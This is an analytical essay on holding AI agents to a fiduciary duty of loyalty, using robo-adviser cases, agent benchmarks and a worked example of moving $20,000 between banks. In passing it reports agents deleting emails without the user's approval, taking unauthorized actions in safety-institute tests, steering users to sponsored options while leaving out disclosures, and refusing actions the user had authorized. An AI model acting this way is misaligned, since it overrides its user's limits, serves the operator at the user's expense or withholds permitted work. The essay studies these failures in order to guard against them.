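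The unfavorable findings about robo-advisers apply more easily to AI agents, because they result from how operators make money and what clients fail to notice. Schwab set the amount of cash in clients' portfolios to meet a revenue target, and language models also favored sponsors when their operator suggested it. Betterment's clients did not notice the trades that the software failed to make, and a traveler does not see the hotels that an agent passed over. In both cases, each person's loss is usually too small to justify a lawsuit.

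### A legal duty of loyalty

As fiduciaries, American robo-advisers must put their clients' interests first. M1, as a registered adviser, owes this duty of loyalty too, but many operators of general-purpose agents may not. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found none that accepted such duties. Google tells users in its terms not to rely on its services for financial advice.

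*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that courts are unlikely to establish a duty of loyalty for AI agents on their own, because the common law expects the person who delegates a task to control the agent directly. The paper calls on Congress to impose the duty on companies that build or run agents, starting with sectors such as finance and healthcare. The duty would apply only within the task the user had delegated.

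Such a duty would go further than the SEC's public cases against robo-advisers, which concerned misleading statements and poor procedures. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, explains that a trustee who invests a client's money in her own venture breaches the duty even if the venture succeeds. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if possible and otherwise neutralize it, so that it cannot influence decisions. If neither is possible, the fiduciary must stop the activity that creates the conflict. According to *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, the SEC's withdrawn 2023 proposal would have required firms to eliminate or neutralize conflicts.

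Lange thinks conflicts of interest are harder to neutralize in AI assistants than in financial advice. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but a company that trains an assistant to keep users engaged has built its own interest into the assistant's behavior. This is a good argument about engagement, but it applies much less to referral fees, which are ordinary commissions that an operator could refuse.

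Cheong and colleagues, the most thorough critics of applying agency law to AI, argue that software has no assets or reputation to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. This objection is weak against Genasci Smith and colleagues' proposal, because companies have assets and reputations to lose. A stronger objection is that the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it and the developer of the app all shape what an agent does. If an agent favors one fund, the cause might be the app's instructions or the model's training. Lange argues that each company should be responsible for what it controls, but a user would still have to find out which company caused the problem.

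Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and penalties may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Khan and Pozen (2019) objected to treating digital platforms as fiduciaries, partly because the label could displace stronger rules. Lange responds by limiting the fiduciary duty to assistants that people use and rely on over time, and by proposing it as an addition to regulation.

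Supporters disagree about whether companies should be able to opt out. Greenwood wants companies to accept specific duties by contract, as legal-software firms already do because law firms need their communications to stay privileged. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that companies should not be able to opt out through standard terms of service. Greenwood's approach could start immediately, but Betterment's 2018 contract is a good reason to prefer Marks's, because it disclaimed any promise about how often the company would harvest losses.

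Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would ban agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense and create a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The bill was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

Someone would also have to turn fiduciary duty into software. Lo and Ross compare language models with robo-advisers on care and loyalty, according to the abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty*, 2026). They propose research on compliance modules and on designing the rules with regulators. A program that forces a model's portfolio back within set limits, like the one in the BiasMix-Finance study, could be a simple compliance module.

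Training may also help. *Loyal Agents* (2026) tested whether agents kept a user's private information from the other party to a deal. Standard training did not protect users' interests, but training against an adversary improved the results.

### Limits on what an agent may do without approval

The Indian brokerage tool placed trades only after the client clicked to approve them, while Wealthfront moved clients into its own fund unless they objected within two weeks. Agents need similar rules about what they may do alone, what they must ask about and what they may never do.

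Where those rules are kept matters a great deal, because a model may not follow an instruction given in a conversation. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a Meta AI security researcher who told her agent in February 2026 to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails anyway. They also report that in 19 of 122 test cases at the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorized actions outside the test's boundaries.

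In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) propose controlling AI agents through application programming interfaces (APIs), which one company's software uses to send requests to another's. A bank's API can reject any transfer above $500, whatever the agent was trying to do. They think such controls are arguably stronger than the legal controls on human agents.

Agents now often log in with the user's own credentials, so the bank cannot tell the agent from the user or know what the user allowed. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry temporary credentials that cover one task, identify the operator and can be canceled at any time.

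*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), an experiment with invented users, supports putting limits in ordinary code. It had 17 open-weight models act for users through platforms whose goals differed from the users'. The models performed worst at handling the platforms' requests for personal data and following the users' rules about consent. A simple rule-based agent did better, and adding a checklist or a firewall to the models closed only a small part of the gap.

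Asking for approval too often would defeat the purpose of having an agent, since many people in Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment did not act on good advice when they had to make the trades themselves. Genasci Smith and colleagues would therefore require approval only for high-stakes actions that are hard to reverse. A client can usually sell an index fund bought by mistake at little cost, but can't take back an email containing bank details.

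When an agent asks for approval, the user sees the proposed action but usually not the alternatives the agent rejected, so the user is more likely to stop a disastrous action than a mediocre one.

### Tests by outsiders with invented clients

Scherer and Lehner audited German robo-advisers by having software fill in the advisers' questionnaires. The same method works for agents, but the tester has to simulate the people and websites an agent deals with as well as the client's answers, because those also affect the agent's choices.

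*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) shows how to build such a test. Each case gives the agent a task, private facts about the user and limits the user will not go beyond, and sets the counterparty's personality and opening move. The agent works through each case under three sets of instructions, two of which tell it to be loyal. The researchers wrote 25 of the 75 public cases after training their own models, so those models could not have learned those answers.

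Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a written contract listing its duties and tested it on 47 invented scenarios. The model passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. It always gave the user a chance to confirm. Some of its failures were refusals to do things the user had authorized.

The test provides much less evidence about kickbacks. Only three scenarios could show whether payments from sellers influenced the agent, and it passed all three. An agent that failed such cases 63 percent of the time would still pass three in a row about one time in 20. Greenwood rightly warns against treating the pass rates as general evidence.

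Testers can also make mistakes. They often use a second language model to judge the replies, and Maier and colleagues found that small errors in this step can reverse a result. When one judge had too little room to write its verdict, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7 percent instead of roughly 65 percent. Another judge mistook the word "sponsoring" in the agent's private reasoning for disclosure to the user. Checking the judge against human raters helps. In *Loyal Agents*, the judge's scores for leaked information had a correlation of 0.78 with those of human raters.

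An independent organization could run these tests regularly, as Condor Capital did with real robo-adviser accounts. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes a project with the Consumer Reports Innovation Lab to test agents' loyalty in closed environments, using a language model as judge. Tests of the live product would be better evidence if the operator could not recognize the testers' accounts.

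### Logs that let someone replay a decision

If Betterment's records had been complete, an examiner could have run the company's tax-loss harvesting rule on past prices and listed every loss the software failed to harvest.

Replaying an agent's decision is harder, because the same input can produce a different answer and the model may have changed. Maier and colleagues ran into this problem when they repeated Wu and colleagues' flight tests. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45 percent of the time, compared with about 71 percent in the original study. They think OpenAI had probably updated the model without changing its name. They could not access two of the four OpenAI models used in the original study.

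A useful log would record the exact model version, the operator's instructions, the options shown to the agent, the user's permissions and the action taken. Model suppliers would also have to keep old versions available to examiners. Greenwood's framework includes a file of the user's spending limits, approved sellers and exclusions, and examiners could check the log against it.

Lange also wants companies to record the reasons for their own training and design decisions. Such records could have exposed Schwab's revenue target, which was not in the portfolio software.

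Logs create a privacy risk because a complete record of what an agent read may include years of private email. Keeping the full log with the user and giving the examiner access only after a complaint would reduce the risk but make routine checks harder. So far, researchers have tested replay only in laboratory reproductions like the one by Maier and colleagues.

### Disclosure of income and instructions

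Schwab disclosed its income from clients' cash but not the revenue target behind it, so operators of AI agents should disclose both how they earn money and any instructions that favor them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a company may violate the duty of loyalty by giving its agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

US advertising guidelines already call for people to disclose connections that could affect the credibility of an endorsement. Genasci Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how regulators will apply these guidelines to agents. Their example is Alexa for Shopping, whose users do not learn how it weighs Amazon's products against others.

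The operator should attach the disclosure with ordinary code rather than rely on the model, since models in the flight tests often left out the sponsorship. Asking a model whether it has a conflict may not help either. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), one model calculated in its reasoning that canceling a research program would raise quarterly income just enough to earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. The study found that models can openly mention such a bonus and treat it as a business reason without identifying it as a conflict.

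Labels made little difference to people's choices in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment. Software may make better use of them, because Allouah and colleagues' shopping agents tended to avoid products labeled as sponsored. Outside testers could also use a standard, machine-readable disclosure to see which sellers to include in their invented cases.

### Moving $20,000 to a better account

Suppose a user has $20,000 in an account that pays 0.4 percent and tells an agent to move it to a better one. Bank A pays 4.0 percent. Bank B pays 3.5 percent and gives the agent's operator $100 for each new customer. The agent chooses Bank B. The user earns $700 a year instead of $80 and is probably pleased, but would have earned $800 at Bank A.

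The agent might have chosen Bank B for several reasons. In the last row of the table, the agent makes a different mistake by breaking a fixed-term deposit to get the money, and the user pays a penalty.

| What went wrong | Duty of loyalty | Approval | Outside tests | Logs and replay | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions favor partner banks | Covers it | Misses it | Catch it | Catch it | Reveals it |
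| The operator's search tool lists only partner banks | Covers it | Misses it | Catch it | Miss it unless someone checks other banks | Reveals the fee but not the missing banks |
| The wording of Bank B's website influenced the model | Probably doesn't cover it | Misses it | Catch it if they use real websites | Catch it if someone changes the wording | Misses it |
| The agent breaks a fixed-term deposit | Doesn't cover it | Catches it if the request mentions the penalty | Catch it only if a test client has such a deposit | Show it afterward | Misses it |

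Approval fails in the first three rows because the request would be something like "Move $20,000 from 0.4 percent to 3.5 percent?", and anyone would agree. Adding the best rate available elsewhere to the request would expose the problem in all three, but the operator would have to get that rate from a source it did not control.

If the instructions are to blame, an examiner can measure their effect by replaying the logged decision with and without them. Suppose the agent picks Bank B in 60 of 100 runs with the instruction and in 20 of 100 runs without it. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain the 40-point gap. If the instruction never steers the agent away from Bank B, the probability that it caused the agent's choice for this user is (60 − 20)/60, or two thirds. Among 10,000 similar users, it would have moved about 4,000 to the worse account,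 costing them $400,000 a year in total. A regulator might well act on that total, even though no single user would sue over $100.

A smaller bias takes more runs to find. The examiner would need about 1,100 runs of each version to reliably detect an increase from 20 to 25 percent.

If the search tool left Bank A off the list, replay gives the same answer with or without any instruction. Rerunning Schwab's portfolio software would have failed in the same way. An outside tester who compared the agent's choice with published interest rates would see the problem immediately.

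In the third row, the operator earned a referral fee and its agent chose the worse bank, so disclosure alone would make even an honest operator look guilty. The operator could clear itself of disloyalty, though not necessarily of carelessness, with a log showing that the instructions were neutral and the list was complete.

Customers may have to pay the deposit penalty themselves. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a commentary on a business blog, reports that three banks, Citi, PNC and Citizens, now hold the customer responsible when an AI agent uses an account. A customer would then have to seek compensation from the agent's operator. If the operator's terms resembled those Greenwood surveyed, it would have accepted no duty of loyalty or care and would probably have limited its liability.
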